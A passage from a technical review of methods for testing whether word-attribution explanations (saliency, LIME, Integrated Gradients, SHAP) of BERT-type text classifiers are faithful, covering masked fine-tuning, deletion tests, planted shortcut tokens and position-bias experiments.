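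### Showing the classifier masked text during training

Hase and colleagues proposed training the classifier itself on masked text, so that the same model can be used and tested. Each text in a batch appears twice, once in full and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on full texts by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. It raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between stand-ins for those tokens.

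They then compared explanations of ordinary BERTs with explanations of BERTs trained this way. The table shows comprehensiveness in percentage points, where higher is better.

| Dataset | LIME, ordinary | LIME, masked training | Integrated Gradients, ordinary | Integrated Gradients, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82 | 75 | 34 | 43 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 52 | 36 | 17 | 12 |
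| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 48 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| FEVER | 34 | 22 | 18 | 14 |
| MultiRC | 40 | 29 | 16 | 12 |

Most scores fell after masked training, which suggests that part of the effect in ordinary models came from the unfamiliar input. A random search on SNLI supports this interpretation. For each text, it tried up to 1,000 random sets of tokens and kept the set with the best sufficiency, where lower is better. The best sets scored −1.5 for ordinary models, so a few tokens were enough to reproduce the confidence on the full text. After masked training, the best sets scored 15.4. Evidently, fragments that produce extreme outputs are easier to find when the classifier has not been trained on fragments.

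LIME still scored better than Integrated Gradients on all five datasets, and also on sufficiency. But LIME hid tokens with an attention mask, as the search methods did, while Integrated Gradients started from [MASK] embeddings, so LIME may have benefited from hiding tokens the same way the test did. Hase and colleagues also report that plain gradients did much worse than the other methods. However, they summed the gradient values for each token, and LayerNorm makes that sum zero, so the result is no evidence against saliency computed with a norm.

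### Masked fine-tuning at every rate

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to every amount of masking. They left half of each training batch unchanged. For each text in the other half, they drew a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and replaced that share of its tokens with [MASK]. They used both a masked and an unmasked copy of the validation data to decide when to stop training.

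They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large on 16 datasets, with between 200 and 549,367 training texts each:

- five on how two texts relate, such as whether one follows from the other (RTE, SNLI, MNLI, QNLI and CB)
- two on whether two texts mean the same (MRPC and QQP)
- two on sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB)
- two on diagnoses in patient records (anemia and diabetes)
- one on whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA)
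- four on answering questions (BoolQ and three bAbI tasks)

Masked fine-tuning did not reduce performance on normal texts, though it took roughly twice as many passes through the data. With every token masked, ordinary classifiers did worse than a rule that always guesses the most common class. After masked fine-tuning, they did about as well as that rule, as one would expect from a model with no evidence.

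A statistical method called MaSF provides a second check. It records the range of values that the network's internal activations take on masked validation texts. It then measures how unusual the activations are for each masked test text and combines the results into one p-value for the test set. A p-value below 0.05 indicates out-of-distribution inputs. Only models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently, even when an attribution method chose which tokens to mask.

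Passing the test means only that it found no difference, which doesn't prove that the inputs are normal. Some of its results are also doubtful. For example, it flagged fully masked bAbI-2 texts after masked fine-tuning, although performance on them looked normal.

The faithfulness test works like Recursive ROAR without retraining. Madsen and colleagues mask the top 10% of tokens, recompute the importance scores on the masked text, mask the next 10%, and compare the performance curve with the one for random masking. The table gives the area between the two curves for RoBERTa-base, which is the average gap between them in percentage points.

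| Method | SST-2, signed | SST-2, absolute | bAbI-2, signed | bAbI-2, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 | 40.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 | 40.3 | 29.1 |
| Saliency, L2 norm | | 12.2 | | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input | −3.7 | 7.1 | 19.7 | 27.3 |

Another method, which searches directly for the masking order that lowers performance most, scored 56.4 on SST-2 and 41.1 on bAbI-2. Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods based on masking are consistently the most faithful. They expected this, because masked fine-tuning makes the classifier's response to [MASK] meaningful. But leave-one-out also masks words just as the test does, and when its scores are recomputed at every step, it comes close to optimising the test directly.

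### How much the signs contribute

On SST-2, leave-one-out scores 39.4 points higher than saliency when it uses signed word scores, but this lead shrinks by 35 points when it uses absolute ones. A signed ranking masks the words that support the label and leaves those that oppose it, while an absolute ranking masks both kinds early, as in the earlier review with both "charming" and "dull".

Random masking on SST-2 leaves an average accuracy of roughly 81%, judging from the relation between the areas and normalised scores that Madsen and colleagues report. Signed leave-one-out lowers this average by 51.6 points to about 30%, well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The remaining words must therefore have pushed the classifier towards the wrong label. This is useful for finding which words to remove to change a decision, but finding all the words that affect the output is a different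 task.

When only absolute scores are compared, leave-one-out's lead over Integrated Gradients on SST-2 shrinks from 19.8 points to 2.9. On bAbI-2 the two methods are about equal, whether the scores are signed or absolute. Signed gradient × input scored −3.7, which means it did worse than random masking. LayerNorm is a likely reason, though signed gradient × input did better on bAbI-2, so it isn't always useless.

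Madsen and colleagues did not test LIME, SHAP, DeepLIFT or attention. LIME and SHAP also hide tokens and might benefit from masked fine-tuning in the same way, but this is a guess. Madsen and colleagues also did not measure faithfulness after ordinary fine-tuning, because they consider the test invalid there. They therefore base their claim that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful on an imperfect comparison with Recursive ROAR. In that comparison, the normalised score of absolute Integrated Gradients on SST-2 rose from 32.9 to 45.3.

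The remedy also can't help with a classifier that is already in use unless its owner fine-tunes it again. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen and colleagues move the masking to pre-training. Their text-generating model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore masked tokens at all masking rates, so its training includes masked inputs from the start. For an explanation to be faithful, they require that its scores predict the effect of changing the input and that the model's training covered that kind of change. SHAP with an arbitrary reference value fails the second requirement.

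### Tests that contradict one another

Even when masked words are always replaced in the same way, different tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares four explanations of a convolutional network's prediction for "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME ranked first and leave-one-out last on how many top words had to be removed to change the label, but their positions were reversed on sufficiency.

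One way to find out which tests to trust is to pair real explanations with random scores and count how often each test rates the real explanation higher. This percentage is called diagnosticity. The table shows the average diagnosticity of each test for BERT on SST, IMDB and news topics.

| Test | Diagnosticity |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 |
| Correlation between scores and probabilities as words are added | 73.3 |
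| Share of words removed before the label changes | 67.6 |
| Correlation between scores and the effects of removing single words | 66.9 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1 |

The score on the last test is so low because removing one word rarely changes the label, which leaves most pairs tied. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also need only five runs of the model per text.

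The figures may understate how good the tests are. One of the six kinds of "real" explanation was the mean of the gradient. If the mean kept its signs, LayerNorm would have reduced it to rounding error on BERT, making about a sixth of the real explanations effectively random. A perfect test would then have scored about 92%. But distinguishing LIME from noise is easier than determining whether LIME is better than Integrated Gradients, and most studies use these tests for that second kind of comparison.

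Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed the "soft" tests that Dhaini and colleagues later used, which erase part of each token's embedding in proportion to its score. Diagnosticity rose from 0.39 with the hard test to 0.53 with the soft one for comprehensiveness, and from 0.35 to 0.46 for sufficiency. These values are much lower than those of Chan and colleagues, perhaps because Zhao and Aletras set negative changes to zero, which creates more ties. DeepLIFT ranked first of five methods on soft comprehensiveness but fourth on the hard version. A partly erased embedding still matches no real word, so the soft tests at best reduce the out-of-distribution problem.

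Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that the amount of text these tests erase depends on a method's average score, a bias that may have helped saliency in Dhaini and colleagues' comparison. Suppose one method scores four tokens 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. Soft comprehensiveness erases 30% of the text on average for the first and 75% for the second, so the second will probably look better. To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods have the same average, and repeat the test for different averages. They tested this correction on the chatbot models Llama and Mistral.

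### Why scores don't transfer between models

Researchers also use deletion tests to decide which of two classifiers is easier to explain. Crothers and colleagues show that this comparison can be badly misleading. They masked words in order of importance until the label changed, and gave a higher "fidelity" score the earlier it changed. On Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, BERT and RoBERTa were almost equally accurate, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7, but their fidelity scores were 30.4 and 11.8. RoBERTa's label never changed on 86% of the texts, compared with 9% for BERT.

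RoBERTa's behaviour is arguably better, because about 91% of the comments are not toxic and removing words from a harmless comment shouldn't make it toxic. The test therefore penalises a classifier for being robust.

Edin and colleagues show that the problem exists even without unfamiliar inputs. For example, two linear models might each have four features, all present, with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. The weights are perfect explanations of both models. Yet removing the features from largest weight to smallest, and averaging the cumulative drop in output after each removal, gives a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, only because the second relies on fewer features.

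One study searched for the best and worst orders in which to remove words from texts given to real classifiers. On short restaurant and business reviews, the best achievable comprehensiveness was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa and 0.8 for one BERT, so a score of 0.25 is good for the first and poor for the second. The study proposes rescaling each score so that the worst order gets 0 and the best gets 1. Trying every order gives the exact values but is feasible only for very short texts. An approximate search took about a minute for 100 tokens.

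Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compare unadjusted scores between models, and the practice continues. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) compares deletion and insertion scores for several BERT-type models that detect dementia from text. It reports weak deletion effects for a model that makes its prediction at a [MASK] position. This could be because the explanations are poor or because such a model responds differently to changes in its input.

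### The case for deletion tests

Hase and colleagues themselves reject the simplest version of the objection. For one trained classifier, replacing the words certainly caused the fall in confidence. A classifier trained on masked texts might have responded differently, but it would be a different classifier. Hase and colleagues object only that users misunderstand what the resulting number means.

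Comparing the result with random masking also removes part of the problem. If masking the top five words lowers the probability by 0.40 and masking five random words lowers it by 0.10, the presence of five masks alone can't explain the difference. But masking a verb may still disturb the classifier more than masking "the", whether or not the verb is evidence for the label.

Comparisons of methods on a single classifier are more reliable than comparisons between classifiers. When Edin and colleagues rescaled the scores, the order of the methods hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau of 0.81 to 0.99 between the old and new rankings. The order of the models changed more, with tau as low as 0.25. Crothers and colleagues criticize the tests but still consider them meaningful for comparing explanations of the same model. Such comparisons still favor methods that mask words in the same way as the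 test.

Finally, some users want to know how deleting words changes the classifier's output. A moderator may ask whether a post would still be classified as hate speech without a certain phrase. Running the classifier on the shortened post answers this, however unusual the post is. This justifies tests that remove a word or a phrase, but not curves that continue until half the text is gone, because few people need to know how a classifier labels heavily masked text.

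## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

Deletion tests change the text, so their results depend partly on how the classifier reacts to missing words. Researchers can avoid this by controlling the training data so they know which words the classifier must use, then checking whether an explanation method ranks those words first. Sarpong and Commey value this approach because it provides a controlled ground truth about what the model relies on, which human markings can't.

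Bastings and colleagues designed such a test for developers who want to find faults in a classifier. In their example, a film review contains the name "eastwood". For the same BERT prediction, saliency scored this token highest, gradient × input and LIME scored it lowest, and Integrated Gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the classifier reacts to names can't tell from these scores whether it does.

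### Planting a shortcut

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but may fail on slightly different texts. For example, BERT classifiers trained on IMDB learn to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Bastings and colleagues planted three artificial shortcuts, using tokens that never occur in the original data.

| Shortcut | Rule | Example |
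|---|---|---|
| Single token | "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1 | "a truly #1 dull film" has label 1 |
| Token in context | "#0" and "#1" set the label only if "contoken" is also present | "a contoken truly dull #1 film" has label 1 |
| Ordered pair | Both "#0" and "#1" are present, and the one that comes first sets the label | "a #0 truly dull #1 film" has label 0 |

The second and third rules imitate real ratings. A "3" alone doesn't make a review negative, and "3 out of 10" loses its meaning if the words are scattered or reordered.

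The test has five steps:

1. Pick random texts from a real dataset, insert the shortcut tokens at random positions and set each label by the rule, whatever the text's real sentiment. Adding these texts makes the dataset 20% larger.
2. For the two-token shortcuts, also insert one of the tokens alone into some original texts and leave their labels unchanged. The classifier then can't treat every strange token as a signal.
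3. Fine-tune one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Check that the first classifier learned the shortcut.
5. Explain its predictions for new texts that all contain the shortcut, and see where the planted tokens rank.

The fourth step has two checks. The classifier trained on mixed data should label almost every new shortcut text correctly, and BERT averaged 99.9%, with a minimum of 99.7%. The classifier trained on the original data should do no better than chance on the same texts, and it scored 50%, so the other words in these texts don't help predict the label. Training on mixed data lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points on average. The checks show that the planted tokens decide the label, though other words may still change the logit slightly.

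The main measure is precision at k, where k is the number of planted tokens that make up the shortcut. If D is the set of test texts and T(x) is the set of planted tokens in text x, then

$$p@k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x)\cap T(x)|}{k}.$$

Suppose a method ranks "contoken" first and "#1" fifth. With k = 2, only one of the top two tokens is planted, so precision is 0.5 for this text. Bastings and colleagues also report how far down the ranking one must go to find all the planted tokens, which is five places here.

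### Saliency finds the planted tokens in BERT

The tests combine three shortcuts with three datasets (SST-2, IMDB and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not), giving nine settings. The table shows each method's lowest and highest precision for BERT and for an LSTM, computed from logits.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency, L2 norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| LIME, [UNK] as replacement, 3,000 samples | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |
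| Integrated Gradients, [MASK] reference (LSTM: [UNK]) | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Mean gradient | 0.38–0.45 | 0.20–0.60 |

For BERT, saliency scored at least 0.96 in eight of the nine settings and 0.87 in the ninth, the token-in-context shortcut in long IMDB reviews. In the LSTM tests, ranking tokens at random scored at most 0.10, and even the weak methods did better.

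The ranking is very different for the LSTM. Gradient × input found the single-token shortcut every time, while saliency scored about 0.5 on the two-token shortcuts, the score a method gets by finding one token of each pair. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, but they didn't test this. For the LSTM on IMDB reviews, gradient × input fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the shortcut changed from a single token to a token in context, so a test with only the simplest shortcut would have missed this weakness.

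Parameter choices also had large effects on the BERT results. With 100 samples instead of 3,000, LIME's precision ranged from 0.44 to 0.91. Replacing hidden words with [UNK] worked better than using [MASK] in seven of the nine settings. Bastings and colleagues think this is because their fine-tuning includes [UNK] but not [MASK]. For Integrated Gradients, going from 100 to 1,000 steps hardly mattered, but a [PAD] reference lowered the precision range to 0.14–0.79, and using probabilities with the [MASK] reference lowered it to 0.28–0.80. All these results come from one trained model per setting, so small differences between methods mean little.

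The mean gradient ranked planted tokens at the top far more often than chance. This is puzzling, because LayerNorm should make the mean gradient zero for every token, leaving only rounding error to determine the ranking. This may be because rounding errors grow with the size of the gradient. The planted token would then have the largest error, and that error would be positive about half the time, so a signed ranking would put the token first in a little under half of the texts, as it did here.

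### Why a zero reference gained nothing

Integrated Gradients with a zero reference matched the precision of gradient × input to two decimals in all nine BERT settings. The average ranks the two methods gave the planted tokens differed by at most one place. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero embedding as the reference for text, but on BERT, taking 1,000 steps along the path from it did no better than the single gradient used in gradient × input.

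LayerNorm probably explains this, although Bastings and colleagues don't discuss it. If the path shrinks every token's summed embedding by the same factor, LayerNorm cancels the shrinking, so the gradient changes only in length, not direction. Adding up these gradients multiplies every token's score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same.

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) prove a closely related result in *LibraGrad*. For LayerNorm by itself, both gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline shrink towards zero as ε does, however many steps Integrated Gradients takes. They studied image classifiers, but LayerNorm is the same operation in BERT.

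Two results support this explanation. On the LSTM, which has no LayerNorm, the two methods differ: Integrated Gradients gets 0.67 and gradient × input gets 0.35 on the token-in-context shortcut in IMDB reviews. On BERT, the two methods also stop matching when the reference is [MASK] or [PAD], because the path then does more than rescale the embeddings. But the explanation holds only if the position and segment embeddings shrink along with the word embeddings. If they stay fixed, the input to LayerNorm changes direction along the path, and the two methods should generally rank tokens differently.

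### When there is nothing to find

A planted shortcut tests how a method behaves when one or two tokens dominate. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok studied the opposite case, where no token should stand out. They trained BERT and ModernBERT on meaningless 20-token texts with random labels. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and the third put different punctuation marks in random order. As expected, the classifiers performed at chance.

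For each text, they recorded which token a method ranked first. Across 1,000 test texts and ten training runs, the top token should fall equally often at each of the 20 positions. They measured how far the results departed from this even spread with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

Comparing their results with those of Bastings and colleagues requires knowing how they combined each token's slopes. They used the ferret toolkit with its default settings. Ferret gets its plain gradient from Captum, which takes absolute values by default, and then adds them up. This gives the L1 norm, which did as well as the L2 norm in the shortcut tests, rather than the mean, which failed them.

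Their "Integrated Gradient" averages the gradients along the path but doesn't multiply them by the change in the input, and ferret adds up the signed values, which LayerNorm cancels in BERT. Their "Integrated Gradient × Input" is the standard method, with a [PAD] reference. The table uses descriptive names and shows the position bias on each dataset.

| Method | BERT: words | BERT: stops and commas | BERT: mixed marks | ModernBERT: words | ModernBERT: stops and commas | ModernBERT: mixed marks |
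|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, L1 norm | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Averaged gradient, signed sum | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

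Saliency had the strongest position bias in five of the six columns. It strongly favoured the first token when ModernBERT was given texts made of full stops and commas. Some methods also had a word bias, meaning that they favoured particular tokens regardless of position. Explanations of ModernBERT, the newer model, had less position bias than those of BERT in 13 of 18 comparisons, but more word bias in 15 of 18.

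Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not reveal saliency's bias. On the texts of mixed punctuation marks, both measures were 0.00 for saliency and close to zero for the other methods. Kamp, Bakker and Blok conclude that the two measures can't detect such biases in a classifier that has failed to learn its task. But zero is also a reasonable result, because these measures depend on how much the output changes, and a classifier that has learned nothing gives almost the same output for every text, even when the top token is removed. The bias measure can still pick up a pattern because it counts which token ranks first, however small its score. Someone looking at coloured highlights could easily be misled, because many displays give the top token the strongest colour even if its score is negligible.

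It is also unclear how much of the bias comes from the methods. Kamp, Bakker and Blok argue that some of it must, because different methods show different biases on the same model. However, random labels control only for the data. A BERT that has learned nothing useful still computes some function of its input, and its output may really be most sensitive to the first token, in which case saliency scores that favor that token would be accurate.

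### Causal sentences

They also tested the methods on a task that both models learned, with F1 scores above 0.98. Each text had three sentences, and the classifier had to tell whether all of them or none of them expressed a cause. Every group of three sentences appeared in all six possible orders. If the same sentence contained the strongest cue in every order, the top token would fall in the first, second and third positions equally often.

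Position bias was much weaker on this task, and plain saliency was no longer the outlier. For causal texts, the averaged gradient was the most biased method on BERT, and Partition SHAP was the most biased on ModernBERT, with a distance of 0.11 compared with 0.01 for LIME. BERT's top tokens fell slightly too often in the last sentence, especially in the non-causal texts. In those texts, the classifier has to respond to the absence of causal words, which is hard to express as a score for any word that is present.

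LIME's top tokens for BERT were mostly causal verbs such as "produce" and "influence". The averaged gradient on ModernBERT also picked punctuation and determiners. Kamp, Bakker and Blok suggest that an explanation is more likely to be biased if it differs from all the others. But this is weak evidence against Integrated Gradients, because the outlier on BERT was the signed sum that LayerNorm cancels.

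These findings are compatible with saliency's success on planted shortcuts. A strong cue probably makes the gradient at its token much larger than the usual differences between positions, but without one, those differences can determine how tokens are ranked. Saliency is therefore least trustworthy when the evidence is weak or spread out, as in ordinary posts that a classifier labels "not hate speech".

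### Joining sentences of different classes

Mosaic tests use real sentences, with no invented tokens. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) joins sentences of different classes into one text, separated by [SEP]. For SST-2, a mosaic might contain two positive and two negative sentences in random order. When a method explains the "negative" logit, positive scores should fall in the negative sentences and negative scores in the positive ones. The mosaics include only sentences that the classifier labelled correctly when each was presented alone.

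TextFocus is the share of the total absolute score that has the right sign for its sentence, after adjusting for sentence length. Suppose the scores explain the negative class in a mosaic with one sentence of each class. In the negative sentence, the positive scores add up to 0.6 and the negative ones to −0.1. In the positive sentence, they add up to 0.1 and −0.4. If the sentences are equally long, the scores with the right sign contribute 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 and the absolute values of all scores add up to 1.2, so TextFocus is 0.83. Random scores get about 0.5.

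They tested six methods on three DistilBERT classifiers. The third dataset contains tweets labelled with one of six emotions.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, [UNK] reference | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP, gradient × input, mean gradient | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Integrated Gradients was the best method overall, although LIME did slightly better on IMDB. When Mariotti and colleagues replaced the trained SST-2 classifier with a randomly initialised one, the average score for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.91 to 0.51, so the high scores depend on what the classifier learned.

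The gradient's poor result is consistent with the shortcut tests, because Mariotti and colleagues used the signed mean, which also failed in those tests. They chose it because TextFocus needs both positive and negative scores, and the L2 norm is never negative, so it cannot mark evidence against a class. DeepLIFT's result is more informative, because its score stayed near chance with every reference token they tried. However, they used Captum's implementation, which applies ordinary gradients in parts of a transformer, so the failure may be due as much to the software as to the method.

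TextFocus is also a coarser test than precision at k, because a method can put its scores in the right sentence and still choose the wrong words within it. Mariotti and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about where the evidence lies can be wrong. For example, a positive review may criticise one of the actors, and TextFocus would penalise a method for correctly giving those words a positive score for "negative".

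### Changing only the gendered words

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) found another way to know which words in natural sentences are relevant. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and wrote a male, a female and a non-binary version of each. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Uncle". BERT had to identify the version. Only the altered words are associated with the label, because the rest of the sentence is the same in every version.

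The test measured the share of each method's total attribution that fell on the altered words. Integrated Gradients did best on every BERT variant, followed by LIME and Grad-SHAP. Gradient × input did best on a small one-layer attention model without pre-training. Like the LSTM result, this shows that a method that does badly on BERT can do well on a simpler network.

The measure favours methods that concentrate their scores on a few words. In a ten-word sentence, saliency might give "she" 0.28 and each of the other words 0.08. Because it ranks the right word first, it would have perfect precision at k, but it would score only 0.28 on this measure. This may partly explain why saliency stands out in the shortcut tests but not in GECOBench.

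Wilming and colleagues say they measure whether an explanation highlights words associated with the label in the data, not whether it is faithful to the model. BERT may have learned stereotypes in pre-training and partly rely on a word such as "kitchen". A method that highlights "kitchen" would then be faithful but score badly. Bastings and colleagues' two checks give much stronger evidence about what the classifier uses.

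### Are planted tokens too easy to find?

A planted token decides the label of every text that contains the shortcut, while an ordinary word such as "charming" only makes one label more likely. A method could therefore find every planted "#1" and still rank five mildly positive adjectives badly.

However, real datasets also contain very strong cues. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) applied an attribution method called HTA to unmodified negative film reviews. In a review that ended with "Rating: 4/10", the top token was "10", with a score of 0.869. In three other reviews, the top tokens were "director" (0.578), "good" (0.286) and "bless" (0.179). The rating was a natural shortcut, much like the ones that Bastings and colleagues planted. Developers most need to find cues of this kind, because a classifier that depends on them will fail on reviews without ratings.

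The objection therefore narrows the conclusion but doesn't overturn it. Bastings and colleagues recommend L2 saliency specifically for finding out whether a simple combination of tokens could determine BERT's label. Their results don't establish that it is the best method for explaining every prediction.

### Finding a cue without knowing its direction

Precision at k credits a method for finding a planted token even if the method can't show which label the token supports. This suits saliency, whose scores have no sign. The measure can also penalise signed methods for scores that are correct by their own definition. In the toy text "not good", the reversal depends on both words, but SHAP's scores for the negative class are +2 for "not" and −0.5 for "good". In a longer text, a ranking from most positive to most negative would put "good" below every neutral word.

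LIME's results suggest that this happened in the shortcut tests. For the token-in-context shortcut in IMDB reviews, its precision was 0.77, but finding both planted tokens meant going down its ranking 97 places on average. If at least one planted token was always in LIME's top two, the other was outside the top two in 46% of the reviews, where it ranked about 208th on average. In the LSTM tests, a random order put a single planted token at about 120th in these reviews. A rank so far below chance suggests that the lower-ranked token often had a negative score. Ranking LIME's tokens by absolute score might have closed part of the gap with saliency. In Madsen and colleagues' masking tests, by contrast, signed scores improved the results of leave-one-out.

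The missing sign is a small problem for a developer looking for a shortcut, who can delete the token and rerun the classifier to see its direction. Someone who has to explain a decision to the person affected needs the sign from the start. TextFocus includes the sign in the score. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which studies features inside a model rather than words, inserts sentiment words of known direction and first checks whether the measured change has the right sign. If it doesn't, the measurement can't support any further claim about faithfulness.

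### From planted data to a real classifier

Bastings and colleagues tested only English texts and two-class tasks, and they warn that other shortcuts or model sizes could give different results. They also chose shortcuts that highlighting important tokens can reveal. A classifier might instead rely on how many words two sentences share or on a grammatical pattern, and a list of important tokens from any method would probably not reveal such a rule.

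Bastings and colleagues suggest repeating the test for one's own case. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a product code followed by a date, for example, can plant a similar pattern in the training data, fine-tune a second classifier and see which method finds the pattern. This takes far less computation than ROAR, which requires retraining at every masking level. All of their experiments together took 35 hours on specialised chips. The developer must then assume that the method also works on the original classifier, which never learned the planted pattern. This assumption is more reasonable when the two classifiers share the same architecture, settings and ordinary training data. The test also covers only the kinds of shortcut that the developer thought of planting.
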